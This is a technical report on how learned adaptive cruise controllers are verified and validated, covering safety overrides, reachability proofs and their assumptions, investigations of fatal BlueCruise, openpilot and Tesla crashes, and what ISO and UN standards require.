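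Headway alone is not an adequate safety measure. If the leader in this example were doing 10 m/s, the limit at 32 m would be −19 m/s², which no ordinary car can achieve. *Safe and Efficient Data-driven Connected Cruise Control* (Xiao and He, 2025) therefore uses a margin based on the distance both cars need to brake. The margin has separate formulas for cases in which the gap is shortest at the start of braking, partway through, or when the follower stops. Treating these cases separately avoids the error in the 40 m/s example.

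The override was tested in simulations of driving behind stop-and-go traffic, using six 500-second recordings of real traffic. The controllers were formulas whose settings had been optimised on traffic data to save energy. One used only data about the vehicle directly ahead, while the other, the connected controller, also received the speeds of vehicles further ahead by radio. The table shows the case in which the override increased the connected controller's energy use the most.

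| Controller | Time below the safe distance, without override | Energy without override | Energy with override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ACC | 10.5% | 5.78 kJ/kg | 5.61 kJ/kg |
| Connected cruise control | 15.8% | 4.20 kJ/kg | 4.23 kJ/kg |

With the override, neither controller ever went below the safe distance. The ordinary controller used 3% less energy, because the override made it accelerate less and waste less in braking. The connected controller used 0.7% more, so even the worse result in this traffic was a small increase. The table doesn't show that the override prevented any collisions, though, because a car can be below the safe distance without colliding.

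### Reachability and the Munich controller

Reachability analysis checks many possible futures at once. The program starts with a range of states, such as every gap from 20 to 22 m and every closing speed from 3 to 4 m/s, instead of simulating a single state. If the follower slows down relative to the leader at 2 m/s², then after 0.1 s the gap must be between 19.61 and 21.71 m and the closing speed between 2.8 and 3.8 m/s. The program repeats this calculation, including every allowed action of the leader at each step. If the resulting ranges never include a gap of zero, a collision is impossible under the assumptions.

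The program usually has to round the ranges outwards to keep the calculation manageable. This can't make it miss a collision, but it can produce false alarms. Passing the check therefore proves that the controller is safe, but a safe controller may still fail.

Althoff and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich use this idea for an override that works with any controller, including a neural network. Every 0.1 s, the override checks whether the car could still stop safely if it carried out the controller's next command and then began emergency braking, even if the leader braked as hard as possible from the moment of the check. If it could, the car carries out the command; otherwise, it begins the emergency braking that the override found to be safe in the previous step.

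The proof is by induction. The system can only be switched on in a state from which an emergency stop is safe, and each step either keeps such a stop available or starts one. The calculation is fast because a higher speed or weaker braking always takes the car further, so checking the worst case covers all the others. In a test scenario with up to eight vehicles in range, the calculation took less than 0.01 s per step.

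Retraining a network normally invalidates its earlier test results, but this proof doesn't depend on the controller, so the guarantee remains valid without recertifying the system's safety. Comfort and fuel use could still get worse, and a worse network would trigger emergency braking more often.

The guarantee can't cover every cut-in, because another driver can enter the lane so close that braking can't prevent a collision. Althoff and colleagues instead require the car to restore a safe distance within a set time, provided that the other vehicle brakes at no more than 2 m/s². If a collision is already inevitable, the car brakes fully to reduce the impact. They prove that the car doesn't cause a collision, but it can still be in one that another driver causes.

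### Whether a provably safe car is comfortable

Emergency braking in the Munich design builds up gradually, with jerk limited to 10 m/s³. Most dangerous situations are over before the car reaches full braking, so passengers rarely feel it. But even at the maximum jerk, the car takes a second to reach a deceleration of 10 m/s². This adds about 15 m to the stopping distance from 30 m/s, which the car has to allow for in its normal following gap.

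Althoff and colleagues tested whether people would notice a difference between the provably safe system and a conventional ACC. In a BMW driving simulator, 31 participants tried both in five scenarios and rated each system from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). The table gives the average ratings, with the provably safe system first.

| Scenario | Feeling of safety | Comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Leader brakes to a standstill | 4.16 / 4.13 | 3.87 / 3.58 |
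| Leader swerves and reveals a stopped vehicle | 4.19 / 3.58 | 4.16 / 2.52 |
| Aggressive cut-in | 3.68 / 3.06 | 3.35 / 2.81 |
| Smooth cut-in | 4.94 / 3.97 | 4.68 / 2.19 |
| Approaching a traffic jam | 2.32 / 1.97 | 2.10 / 1.87 |

The provably safe system had the higher average in every row. The difference in how safe participants felt was statistically significant in every scenario except the first, and the difference in comfort was significant in the middle three. Participants also rated the system's following distance as close to appropriate in most scenarios, so proving safety didn't seem to require an annoyingly large gap.

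The conventional system was a fairly weak baseline, however. It accounted for only one leading vehicle and not for cut-ins, and the largest differences are in the scenarios where these limitations matter. The simulator also didn't move, so participants couldn't feel the braking, which makes the comfort ratings less convincing than the safety ratings.

A provably safe system can still feel unsafe. In the traffic jam, participants rated both systems poorly, and about three quarters wanted to intervene, even though the provably safe system would have stopped in time. On a real road, many of them would probably have braked.

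### A learned controller that failed verification

An override makes a car safe without showing anything about the learned controller. Lin, Verwer and Dolan (2020), in *Safety Verification of a Data-driven Adaptive Cruise Controller*, verified the learned controller directly. (This is not the Lin whose group studied delayed brakes.)

Their controller, learned from recordings of people driving on highways, switches between several driving modes instead of using a neural network. It sorts the speeds and gap into ten types of situation, and the sequence of situations determines the mode. Each mode uses a simple formula to set the acceleration from the relative speed and the gap. This structure let them translate the controller exactly into input for SpaceEx, a program for reachability analysis. The recordings didn't contain every possible sequence of situations, so they added the missing transitions,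 each of which returns the controller to its initial state.

The analysis showed that the learned controller could collide, partly because it brakes too weakly. A version with a single formula never brakes harder than about 1.7 m/s², even when it approaches a stationary car at 33 m/s. The simulated car could brake at 4 m/s². Lin and colleagues then added a rule that applies full braking whenever the headway falls below a limit, and they suggest a limit of two seconds on highways. The analysis proved that the controller could not collide with this rule in place, and the controller still drove more like a human than existing cruise controllers did.

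This proof applies only to certain settings, which the earlier version of the paper, *Learning a Safety Verifiable Adaptive Cruise Controller from Human Driving Data* (2019), lists in full. Both cars can brake at up to 4 m/s², the leader starts 150 m ahead, and the follower responds without delay. The leader may brake at any time, but its speed never drops below 22 m/s (79 km/h) in the highway scenarios or 3 m/s (11 km/h) in the urban ones, so the proof doesn't cover a leader that stops.

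Whether the two-second rule is provably safe can depend on one entry in a table of settings, the leader's minimum speed. Suppose the follower is travelling at 33 m/s and the leader at 22 m/s when the gap falls to 66 m, which is a headway of two seconds. Both can brake at 4 m/s². If the leader never drops below 22 m/s, the follower has plenty of room. But if the leader brakes to a standstill, the follower needs an initial gap of 76 m to avoid a collision, so it hits the stationary leader at about 32 km/h.

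### Repairing learned controllers

Retraining a learned controller that fails verification may create new faults elsewhere. In November 2026, *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* presented a way to change only the commands that cause the failure.

The method works on controllers that divide the states into small cells and give one command for each cell. Reachability analysis follows ranges of states forward until some of them lead to a collision. The program then looks for a different command that avoids the collision. If none exists, because the car is already too close and too fast, the program goes back one step and looks for a different command there. It stops when the analysis reaches a collision-free set of states that the car can never leave, which proves safety for unlimited time.

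The five ACC controllers tested each collided in 12% to 33% of 1,000 sampled runs before the repair and in none afterwards. The repair changed about 8% to 13% of the controllers' outputs, depending on how much information the program had in advance about which states were hopeless. A comparison method, which retrained the same type of controller on its failures, also passed verification in the end but changed 97% of the outputs. Another method continued training a neural network with a safety reward, and all five copies still had some collisions.

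The simulated vehicle is very unlike a real car. The leader always drives at constant speed, and the follower can change its relative speed at up to 100 m/s², more than ten times what ordinary brakes can do. In this model, a car closing at 30 m/s can avoid a collision from a gap of 4.5 m, but with realistic braking of 8 m/s² it would need 56 m. The proof therefore covers starting states from which any real car would crash. The method could be run again with realistic brakes, but the published certificates don't apply to a real ACC.

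The paper also includes a test of a simulated car that had to steer around two obstacles. The original controller had no collisions in 1,000 runs, but it failed verification because the analysis found a possible collision after three steps. The program fixed this in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells, some of them in regions that the runs had almost never visited. The possible collision could be a rare failure that the runs missed or a false alarm from rounding. Either is consistent with the runs, which only put an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate.

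### What the proofs assume

The table compares the conditions under which each guarantee holds. The rule in the Tayab study has no formal proof, but the safe-distance formula implies similar conditions.

| Work | Braking | Sensing and response | Other traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tayab and colleagues | 3 m/s² for both cars | Exact measurements, reaction within 1 s | One leader, no cut-ins |
| Xiao and He | Known limits for both cars | Exact measurements, including the leader's acceleration | One lane |
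| Althoff and colleagues | Own car 10 m/s², leader at most 10.5 m/s² | Errors within known bounds, sensor range of 200 m | Same direction; cut-in vehicles brake at no more than 2 m/s² |
| Lin and colleagues | At most 4 m/s² for both cars | Exact measurements, no delay | One leader, which never stops |
| *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair* | Relative acceleration up to 100 m/s² | Exact measurements | One leader at constant speed |

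Symbolaris' *Case Study* describes a broader proof that covers any number of cars on a street, even when new ones enter the lane, but the cars are all part of one distributed control system. Althoff and colleagues point out that proofs of this type require every vehicle to be automated, so they don't apply to ordinary traffic.

The Munich assumptions are the most realistic, but they can still fail. On a wet road, both cars might brake only half as hard as assumed. In steady following at 30 m/s, the follower then needs only about 2 m more space, because the braking distances of both cars grow together. But if the car is approaching a stationary vehicle, its stopping distance grows by 45 m, and the vehicle ahead has no braking distance to offset the increase. Worn tyres or a heavy load on the follower alone would have a similar effect.

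Sensor errors are another example. Althoff and colleagues suggest, as one option, setting the bounds at four standard deviations, which covers 99.994% of measurements if the errors are normally distributed. At ten measurements a second, about two an hour would fall outside the bounds. A single bad measurement will rarely cause a collision, since the leader would have to brake fully at the same moment. But real sensor errors can last for several seconds, for example when radar loses track of the leader, and then the bounds fail for many measurements in a row.

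### Who has to check the assumptions

The verification program can't check any of these assumptions, because they are part of its input. The researchers have to state them, and the car's manufacturer has to show that they are true of the car. For braking, this means testing with worn tyres, a full load and a wet road. Althoff and colleagues did part of this by comparing commanded with actual braking in more than 50 runs of a detailed brake simulation, and added a safety allowance of 0.75 m/s². They describe driving experiments as the way to set it for a real car.

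Sensor errors have to be measured in the weather and traffic where people will use the system. Assumptions about other drivers have to be tested against traffic data, and an assessor independent of the manufacturer should check that the data come from roads like those where the system will be used. Someone also has to confirm that the car's software behaves the same way as the model in the proof. After the sale, the condition of the brakes and tyres depends on the owner's maintenance, so the car would ideally monitor its own braking and increase the following gap if its braking gets worse.

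Estimating how often the proof's assumptions fail is easier than estimating the collision rate, because leaders brake harder than 4 m/s² far more often than cars crash. A tester can count these cases in recordings without running the controller. If a leader brakes harder than assumed in 1 of every 10,000 events, the proof covers the other 9,999, and the tester can concentrate simulations on the events it doesn't cover.

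## What crashes on the road show

Replay tests and most of the proofs assume that the controller knows where the vehicle ahead is. In two fatal crashes that US investigators examined in detail, the car kept its speed until it hit a stationary vehicle. Researchers can use crashes like these to check which failures a replay test would have found.

### Two BlueCruise crashes

BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, combines ACC with lane centring. Nothing in the investigations suggests that its ACC is a learned controller, and Ford's engineers chose the limit that investigators singled out.

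In March 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings on two crashes from early 2024, each involving a Ford Mustang Mach-E driving at night with BlueCruise on. In San Antonio, the car was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) when it hit a Honda stopped in the centre lane of a motorway, and the Honda's driver died. Eight days later in Philadelphia, another Mach-E was doing 72 mph in a work zone with a 45 mph limit when it hit a Hyundai stopped behind a broken-down Toyota. The drivers of both stopped cars died. In both crashes, neither the Mach-E nor its driver braked or steered before the impact.

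Above 65 mph, this ACC does not slow for a stationary vehicle, which Ford defines as one that the sensors have never detected moving. A leader that brakes to a stop ahead does not count as stationary, because the sensors have already tracked it moving. The owner's manual does not mention the 65 mph limit.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, puts the limit at 62 mph in *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025), compared with the NTSB's 65 mph. Both agencies relied on information from Ford, and neither explains the difference. Since 62 mph is almost exactly 100 km/h, the engineers may have set the limit in metric units, and 65 mph may be a rounded figure or a dashboard reading, which tends to be slightly high. The limit could also vary between model years, because the NTSB examined two 2022 cars and NHTSA covered 2021 to 2024. The difference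 doesn't affect either crash, because both cars were travelling at over 70 mph.

The NTSB attributes both crashes mainly to the Ford drivers. The probable cause in San Antonio was that the Ford driver relied too much on the automation and so became distracted, likely by the navigation screen. The system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda also contributed, as did the Honda's position, which may have been due to its driver being drunk.

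The probable cause of the Philadelphia crash was the driver's impairment by alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and distraction, likely by a phone. Speeding contributed, as did Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run without the function that ties the set speed to the speed limit.

### Why Ford's ACC ignores stationary vehicles

Ford told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms. Radar is good at measuring the speed of moving objects but poor at telling stationary ones apart, because a road sign, a bridge and a stopped vehicle all approach at the car's own speed. A car that brakes hard for a bridge may be hit from behind.

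The problem gets worse with speed because the car has to decide earlier. Braking at 3 m/s² takes 141 m from 65 mph and 187 m from 75 mph. According to Ford, the sensors are more likely to pick the wrong target at these distances.

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if real hazards are rare enough. Suppose a car passes 100,000 signs and bridges for every stopped vehicle in its lane, and mistakes one in 10,000 of them for a vehicle (both figures are invented). It would then brake needlessly ten times for each time it braked for a real hazard. Ford's rule avoids the needless braking by leaving the real hazard to the driver and to automatic emergency braking (AEB).

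AEB was switched on in both cars but did not brake. It acts only when the combined camera and radar data give the highest of six confidence levels. Ford told investigators it would not expect current systems of this type to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle when travelling at high speed in the dark. AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations* reports that, according to the NTSB, even the latest versions of BlueCruise would not have prevented the crashes.

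Stopping on a fast road is dangerous too. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes two cars that stopped completely on freeways before the impacts. In a replay test with no vehicle behind the follower, such a stop would count as a success, so a designer would score better by making the opposite choice to Ford's.

### Replaying the two crashes

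In San Antonio, the Honda was clearly visible from about 400 m away. Stopping from 74.7 mph within that distance requires braking at only 1.4 m/s². A replay test would have given the controller the exact gap throughout, so even a controller limited to braking at 3 m/s² could have stopped easily. The test would probably have recorded no collision, although the real crash killed someone.

The Philadelphia crash is less clear. The view extended at least 160 m, and stopping from 71 mph within 160 m takes a deceleration of 3.15 m/s². A controller limited to braking at 3 m/s² would have hit the Hyundai at about 25 km/h, while one using a real car's full braking would have stopped with plenty of room. But another car ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped vehicles and may have hidden them until late. The Ford's main recorder stored only the two seconds before the impact, so the NTSB couldn't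 establish when that car changed lanes.

Those two seconds show what the Ford's sensors had detected:

| Time before impact | Vehicle detected ahead |
|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.8 s | A moving one, 71 m ahead and about 5 m to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 s | None |
| 0.4 s | A stationary one, 15 m ahead, at the lowest confidence level |
| 0.2 s | The same one, 8 m ahead |

The moving vehicle was probably the one that had swerved. By the time the system registered the Hyundai, braking at 8 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed only from 72 to about 63 mph. By then, even a controller that had done well in replay tests could not have prevented the crash.

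A tester could reproduce this failure with two changes to the simulation. The leader would have to be stationary from the start, which is rare in recorded car-following events, and the simulation would have to hide it from the controller whenever the real sensors or Ford's rule would. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) would then hit the leader at full speed too.

Adding only Ford's rule would not be enough. In almost every car-following event, the leader is moving when the follower first detects it, so the rule would almost never apply.

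### The openpilot investigation

Comma.ai sells a device that drivers can fit to many existing cars. Its open-source software, openpilot, can control ACC and lane centring. NHTSA opened investigation PE26007 on 21 September 2026, Lambert reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (2026). The investigation covers about 30,000 devices and five crashes into stopped or slow vehicles in the car's own lane. Three people died in two of the crashes, and 11 others were injured.

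NHTSA has confirmed that the system was on or engaged in "multiple crashes", so it is unclear whether it was controlling the speed in all five. The regulator's early view is that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to the in-lane vehicles". The controller, which calculates the acceleration, may have worked correctly if the system never detected the vehicle. But if the system detected the vehicle and braked too late or too gently, a replay test might have revealed the fault.

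Modified software complicates the case further. In February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 hit a stopped police car in Louisiana, killing two passengers in the back of the Toyota. In its crash report, comma.ai wrote that the device appeared to have been running third-party software. IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese news report, identifies the software as FrogPilot, a version of openpilot modified and maintained by other developers, and says comma.ai had not yet responded to a request for comment.

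According to IT之家, comma.ai warns on its website that stationary vehicles in the lane can impair openpilot's ACC, and states that openpilot limits its braking by design.

It is hard to say how much of the speed control in these crashes was learned. A system can use a neural network to detect vehicles but calculate the acceleration with a hand-written formula, or leave distance control to the car's own equipment. Castillo (2026), in *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes*, relays early reports from Rivian owners that openpilot relied on the car's own radar for distance control, but has not verified whether current versions still do. The amount may therefore differ between cars and software versions, and it would be premature to count the five crashes as failures of a learned controller.

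### Losing sight of the leader

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, uses only cameras to monitor the road. NHTSA investigated whether the system detects when glare, dust or fog makes the cameras unreliable. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla says a later update to the function that detects poor visibility might have affected three of the nine.

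NHTSA found more crashes in similar conditions when it reviewed Tesla's answers. In each, FSD lost track of a lead vehicle or never detected it. In March 2026, NHTSA moved the investigation, which covers about 2.4 million vehicles, to its next stage.

When a car-following controller gets no data about the car ahead, it behaves as if the road were empty, so the IDM would speed up. Neither the model's crash-free guarantee nor an override that compares the gap with a safe distance protects against a crash then, because both depend on detecting the car ahead.

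Testers could easily add such dropouts to a replay test. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s with a headway of 1.5 s, and the system loses track of the leader just as it starts braking to a standstill at 4 m/s². If the follower holds its speed during the dropout and then brakes at 8 m/s², it avoids a collision as long as the dropout lasts less than about 3.3 s. If it can brake at only 3 m/s², the limit is 0.25 s. Measuring how often real dropouts occur and how long they last is harder, especially in bad weather.

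The next table lists what a replay test would need in order to reveal each kind of failure.

| Failure | Crashes | What the test would need |
|---|---|---|
| ACC ignores vehicles never seen moving | Both BlueCruise crashes | A leader that is stationary from the start, and the rule that hides it |
| Late detection | Philadelphia | Detection distances measured with real sensors |
| Losing the leader | Tesla in poor visibility | Realistic dropouts in the leader's data |
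| Braking too weakly | Possibly openpilot | Leaders that brake hard, or high closing speeds |
| Inattentive driver | Both BlueCruise crashes | A model of the driver |

Of these failures, an ordinary replay test could reveal only weak braking. The others depend on the controller's input or on the driver, and the test leaves out both.

### Why crash counts give no rate

Five openpilot crashes among 30,000 devices may sound like a lot or a little, but the collision rate depends on how far people drove with the system on. If each device had controlled a car for 1,000 km, the rate would be one crash per 6 million km. At 20,000 km each, it would be one per 120 million km. (Both distances are invented.)

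American regulators don't routinely collect this mileage. The NTSB recommended in 2017 that NHTSA require manufacturers to report it, and in 2020 classed the lack of action as unacceptable. In the Ford case, however, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025) asks for the total distance driven with BlueCruise on, broken down by model, model year and system version. It also asks for the engineering reasons behind any speed above which the system restricts its braking.

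The crash counts are unreliable too. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required manufacturers to report serious crashes if a Level 2 system was on at any point in the 30 seconds beforehand. A crash counts as serious if, for example, someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, or a vehicle had to be towed. But a manufacturer can report only crashes it knows about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

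By December 2025, Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, while Ford had filed 35. These counts depend partly on how each company learns of crashes, so the 70-fold difference doesn't measure the systems' relative safety. For Tesla, 83% of reports began with data that the cars transmitted. Ford's data programmes were not designed to find crashes and did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. The NTSB concluded that the database probably doesn't reflect the full extent of Level 2 crashes.

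Tesla's count is probably incomplete too. NHTSA believes Tesla may have under-reported the low-visibility crashes because of limits in its internal data and labelling. Neowin's *NHTSA opens fresh investigation into Tesla over handling of Autopilot and FSD* describes a separate inquiry into reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crashes. Tesla blames the delays on a data collection fault that it says it has fixed.

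The order also covers crashes that another driver caused and crashes in which the driver had already switched the system off. These raise the count without showing a fault in the controller. Because the order starts at Level 2, a crash with only ACC on does not have to be reported. The database therefore couldn't provide a collision rate for ACC alone, even if the mileage were known.

### How drivers hide failures

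Drivers correct most of a controller's failures before they become crashes. If f is the number of failures per kilometre that need a driver's intervention and m is the share that the driver misses, then

crashes per km = f · m

Suppose a controller fails once every 10,000 km and the driver misses one failure in 1,000. The car then crashes once every 10 million km. Without the driver's corrections, it would crash once every 10,000 km, or about once a year for a person who drives an average distance.

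The Ford investigation gives some idea of what crash counts miss. NHTSA found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash for Ford's Level 2 vehicles. In the reports without a crash, it noticed a trend of complaints that ACC had not detected or responded to a stopped or slow vehicle. Owners often wrote that they had to brake hard or that AEB intervened. The 2,004 reports also cover other problems, so they can't be used to calculate a ratio of ACC failures to crashes. Most drivers who brake in time probably never file a report.

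The two factors in the formula also affect each other. If a better controller fails only once every 100,000 km, but its driver pays less attention and misses one failure in 100, the crash rate stays the same. In each of its Level 2 investigations, the NTSB has found that drivers relied too much on the automation.

Ford's camera-based monitoring did not prevent this. It warned drivers who looked away for five seconds, but a 0.2 s glance at the road reset the timer. In San Antonio, the driver looked back and forth between the navigation screen and the road in the last five seconds before the crash, and the system classed him as attentive. In Philadelphia, the driver was probably holding a phone at the top of the steering wheel, and the system recorded her as looking at the road.

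### Field evidence on crash rates

Comparing the crash rates of similar cars with and without a system avoids some of these problems, because nobody has to know whether the system was on. A 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, summarised by the NTSB, compared model-year 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar cars that had only crash avoidance functions such as AEB. After accounting for factors including headlights and visibility, it found no lower crash rate for the cars with Level 2. The institute concluded that Level 2 systems are mainly a convenience.

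This is useful evidence against assuming that ACC prevents crashes, but it doesn't show that ACC has no effect. Both groups had crash avoidance functions, so any benefit had to be in addition to that of AEB. Level 2 also includes lane centring, and harm from inattention could cancel out a benefit from keeping a longer gap. The cars are fairly old, and the result is not about learned controllers.

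A comparison of this kind also dilutes the effect, because it includes driving with the system off. Suppose ACC reduces crashes by 10% while it is on, and drivers use it for a quarter of their distance. The total then falls by only 2.5%, if crashes would otherwise be equally likely in both kinds of driving. To have an 80% chance of detecting that at the usual 5% significance level, a study with equal mileage in both groups would need about 25,000 crashes in each. If ACC were always on, about 1,500 would be enough.

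Comparing the same cars with ACC on and off would avoid the dilution but introduce a different bias. People tend to switch ACC on when driving is easy, such as on a motorway in good weather, so the crash rate with ACC on could be lower even if ACC did nothing. A fairer study would match each stretch driven with ACC to one without it on the same road and in similar traffic. It would also count hard braking by the driver, since most of the controller's failures would show up that way.

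## What standards and approval rules ask for

None of the main standards and approval rules sets a maximum collision rate for ordinary ACC. They limit what ACC has to do, require manufacturers to look for hazards, and mostly let manufacturers justify how much testing is enough. A zero-collision replay test can be part of that justification, but it doesn't by itself satisfy the standards or rules.

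Companies follow standards voluntarily, while approval rules are law. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) explains that the two overlap. For example, UN Regulation 157 requires assessors to be competent in the standard ISO 21448.

| Document | What it covers | Does it apply to ordinary ACC? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 15622 | Performance and track tests of ACC | Yes |
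| ISO 26262 | Hazards caused by faults | Yes |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault | Yes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Machine learning and other AI in vehicles | Yes, if a safety-related part is learned |
| ISO 34502 | Scenario-based evaluation of automated driving | No |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous vehicles | No |
| UN Regulation 171 | Sustained steering and speed assistance together | Only if combined with lane centring |
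| UN Regulation 157 | Automated lane keeping (Level 3) | No |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | No |
| UN rules of June 2026 | Automated driving systems | No |

### What ISO 15622 expects of ACC

The 2018 edition of ISO 15622 is still current, but ISO has put a draft fourth edition to a vote of its members. According to its summary, the draft still does not require ACC to react to stationary or slow-moving objects.

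ISO defines a vehicle as "slow-moving" if its speed is below 1 m/s or below 10% of the ACC car's speed, whichever is higher. In a car travelling at 108 km/h, ACC therefore doesn't have to react to a vehicle moving at 10 km/h.

The standard has four track tests. They check whether the car stops automatically behind a stopping vehicle (only for ACC that works down to standstill), how far away it detects a vehicle, whether it picks the right vehicle to follow, and whether it keeps following in a bend. Unlike a replay test, these tests use real sensors. But none covers cut-ins, and a few runs on a track can't establish a collision rate.

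ISO expects an ACC of this type to try to stop behind a vehicle it is already tracking, but only "within its limited deceleration capabilities". Suppose the limit is 3.5 m/s², and both cars are travelling at 108 km/h with a headway of 2 s, or 60 m. If the leader brakes to a stop at 8 m/s², it travels another 56 m. The follower then has 116 m to stop but needs 129 m, so it hits the leader at about 33 km/h even if it starts braking at once.

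ACC alone is therefore not designed to prevent every collision. When a situation requires more braking than ACC provides, the driver or AEB has to supply it. A collision in a replay test doesn't necessarily mean that a controller violates ISO 15622, and a controller can fail one of the track tests without colliding.

### Faults, limitations and learned parts

ISO 26262 covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when nothing in the system has broken. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) quotes the standard's name for this subject, the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF).

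ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults, such as a broken wire that stops the brake command from reaching the brakes. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as a network braking too gently because its training data contained no lead vehicles that braked hard. Ford's decision to let ACC ignore stationary vehicles at high speed also falls under ISO 21448, because the system did what its engineers intended. A replay test mostly provides evidence about ISO 21448 hazards, since nothing in the simulated car breaks.

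ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds guidance for systems that contain AI, including how developers choose and check their training and test data. Under this guidance, overlap between a learned ACC's training and test events is a safety issue.

The other two standards are written for automated driving, but an ACC developer can use parts of them. ISO 34502 describes how to evaluate a system on motorways scenario by scenario. It sorts the causes of danger into perception, other traffic and control of the vehicle. Of these, a replay test covers only other traffic, and within that only the vehicle directly ahead.

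UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL, lists what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle has to address. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The standard doesn't set a maximum collision rate.

### From an acceptance criterion to a validation target

ISO 21448 distinguishes an acceptance criterion from a validation target. The acceptance criterion is the level of risk that counts as reasonable, for example one injury per 20 million km. The validation target is the test result that would show the system meets that criterion, for example 30,000 km without a certain kind of error.

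Under the standard, a manufacturer can justify the criterion by arguing that the system is at least as safe as comparable existing ones, that it prevents more harm than it causes, or that reducing the risk further would not be practicable. Betschinske and colleagues work through the standard's example of an AEB system that brakes for no reason. In that example, needless braking must not happen more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.

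The example starts from traffic statistics. Dividing the distance driven in a year by the number of rear-end collisions gives the average distance between collisions, and a safety factor makes the criterion stricter. The next step uses the fact that most errors don't hurt anyone:

R = A / (P_E · P_C · P_S)

Here A is the acceptable rate of harm, and R is the acceptable rate of the error. P_E is the chance that the error happens in a situation where it is dangerous, P_C the chance that nobody then corrects it, and P_S the chance that the result is serious enough to count as harm. The zero-failure formula then gives a test distance of 3.0/R at 95% confidence.

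The table applies this to an ACC that sometimes brakes too late. All the input figures are invented.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human benchmark | 500 billion km ÷ 50,000 rear-end collisions with injuries | One per 10 million km |
| Acceptance criterion | Half the human rate | One injury per 20 million km |
| Chance that late braking injures someone | 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.25 | 1 in 2,000 |
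| Acceptable rate of late braking | 20 million km ÷ 2,000 | One per 10,000 km |
| Validation target | 3.0 × 10,000 km | 30,000 km without late braking |

Without the third step, the test would have to cover 60 million km without an injury. Looking for the error instead of the injury makes it 2,000 times shorter.

The 1,881 highD events cover about 630 km, or 2% of the 30,000 km. The target is also for late braking, whereas the replay test counts only collisions. The early follower in the worked example had only 3 m to spare. That is a success in a replay test, but a tester might well class it as late braking. To use a replay test for this target, the tester has to define late braking in advance and count every case.

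If one case occurs before the end, the test fails. Depending on how severe the case was, the manufacturer has to change the system, and then start a new test instead of extending the old one.

### What the calculation takes for granted

The result depends heavily on how often drivers correct dangerous late braking. The table assumes they fail to do so 1% of the time. If they fail 10% of the time, the target rises from 30,000 to 300,000 km. Putze and colleagues object that the standard's example treats such figures as known from field data, when they can depend on the system itself. Drivers may pay less attention to a better ACC, so a figure measured with an older one could be too optimistic.

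Putze and colleagues also point out that the example considers only one kind of error. A learned ACC can brake too late, but it can also brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. If each error gets half of the acceptable risk, the target for late braking doubles to 60,000 km. Their third objection is that the formula needs probabilities that account for the error and the situation as well as whether the driver reacted, because the chance of serious harm can depend on all three.

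Betschinske and colleagues note that ISO 21448 also requires the driving to sufficiently cover the relevant scenarios, both known and unknown, so 30,000 km on one quiet motorway would not be enough. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes splitting the overall criterion into separate targets for each class of scenario. An ACC could then have separate targets for hard-braking lead vehicles, cut-ins and queues, and many steady-following events could not make up for a missing class.

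Putze and colleagues examined the clauses of ISO 21448 on evaluating risk and planning tests, and found that none requires a manufacturer to quantify the risk. A statement that a learned ACC complies with the standard therefore doesn't imply any particular collision rate. A reader would have to ask for the acceptance criterion, the validation target and the reasons for both.

### Approval rules for driver assistance

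UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems, which help the driver control steering and speed together for a sustained period. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, drivers are always responsible and must constantly monitor the road and the system. The regulation applies to ACC combined with lane centring, but not to ACC on its own, which only controls speed.

In the EU, the regulation applies only to cars that have such a system. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026) added these systems, marked "if fitted", to the list of requirements for approving mass-produced cars.

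An ordinary ACC is still subject to general vehicle law. ISO 15622, for instance, refers to UN Regulation 13-H on passenger car brakes. Those rules cover whether the brakes work, but not whether a controller applies them early enough.

### Regulation 157 and its careful driver

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, where the system drives and the person may stop watching the road until it signals them to take over. The regulation originally applied at speeds up to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h.

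Regulation 157 compares the system with a "competent and careful" human driver in three situations, rather than requiring it to avoid every collision. Alms and colleagues list these as a cut-in, a cut-out that reveals a slower or stopped vehicle, and a leader that brakes. The regulation calls the third "car-following", which they consider misleading because traffic researchers use the term much more broadly. A result for the regulation's "car-following" scenario is therefore not comparable with a result for recorded car-following events.

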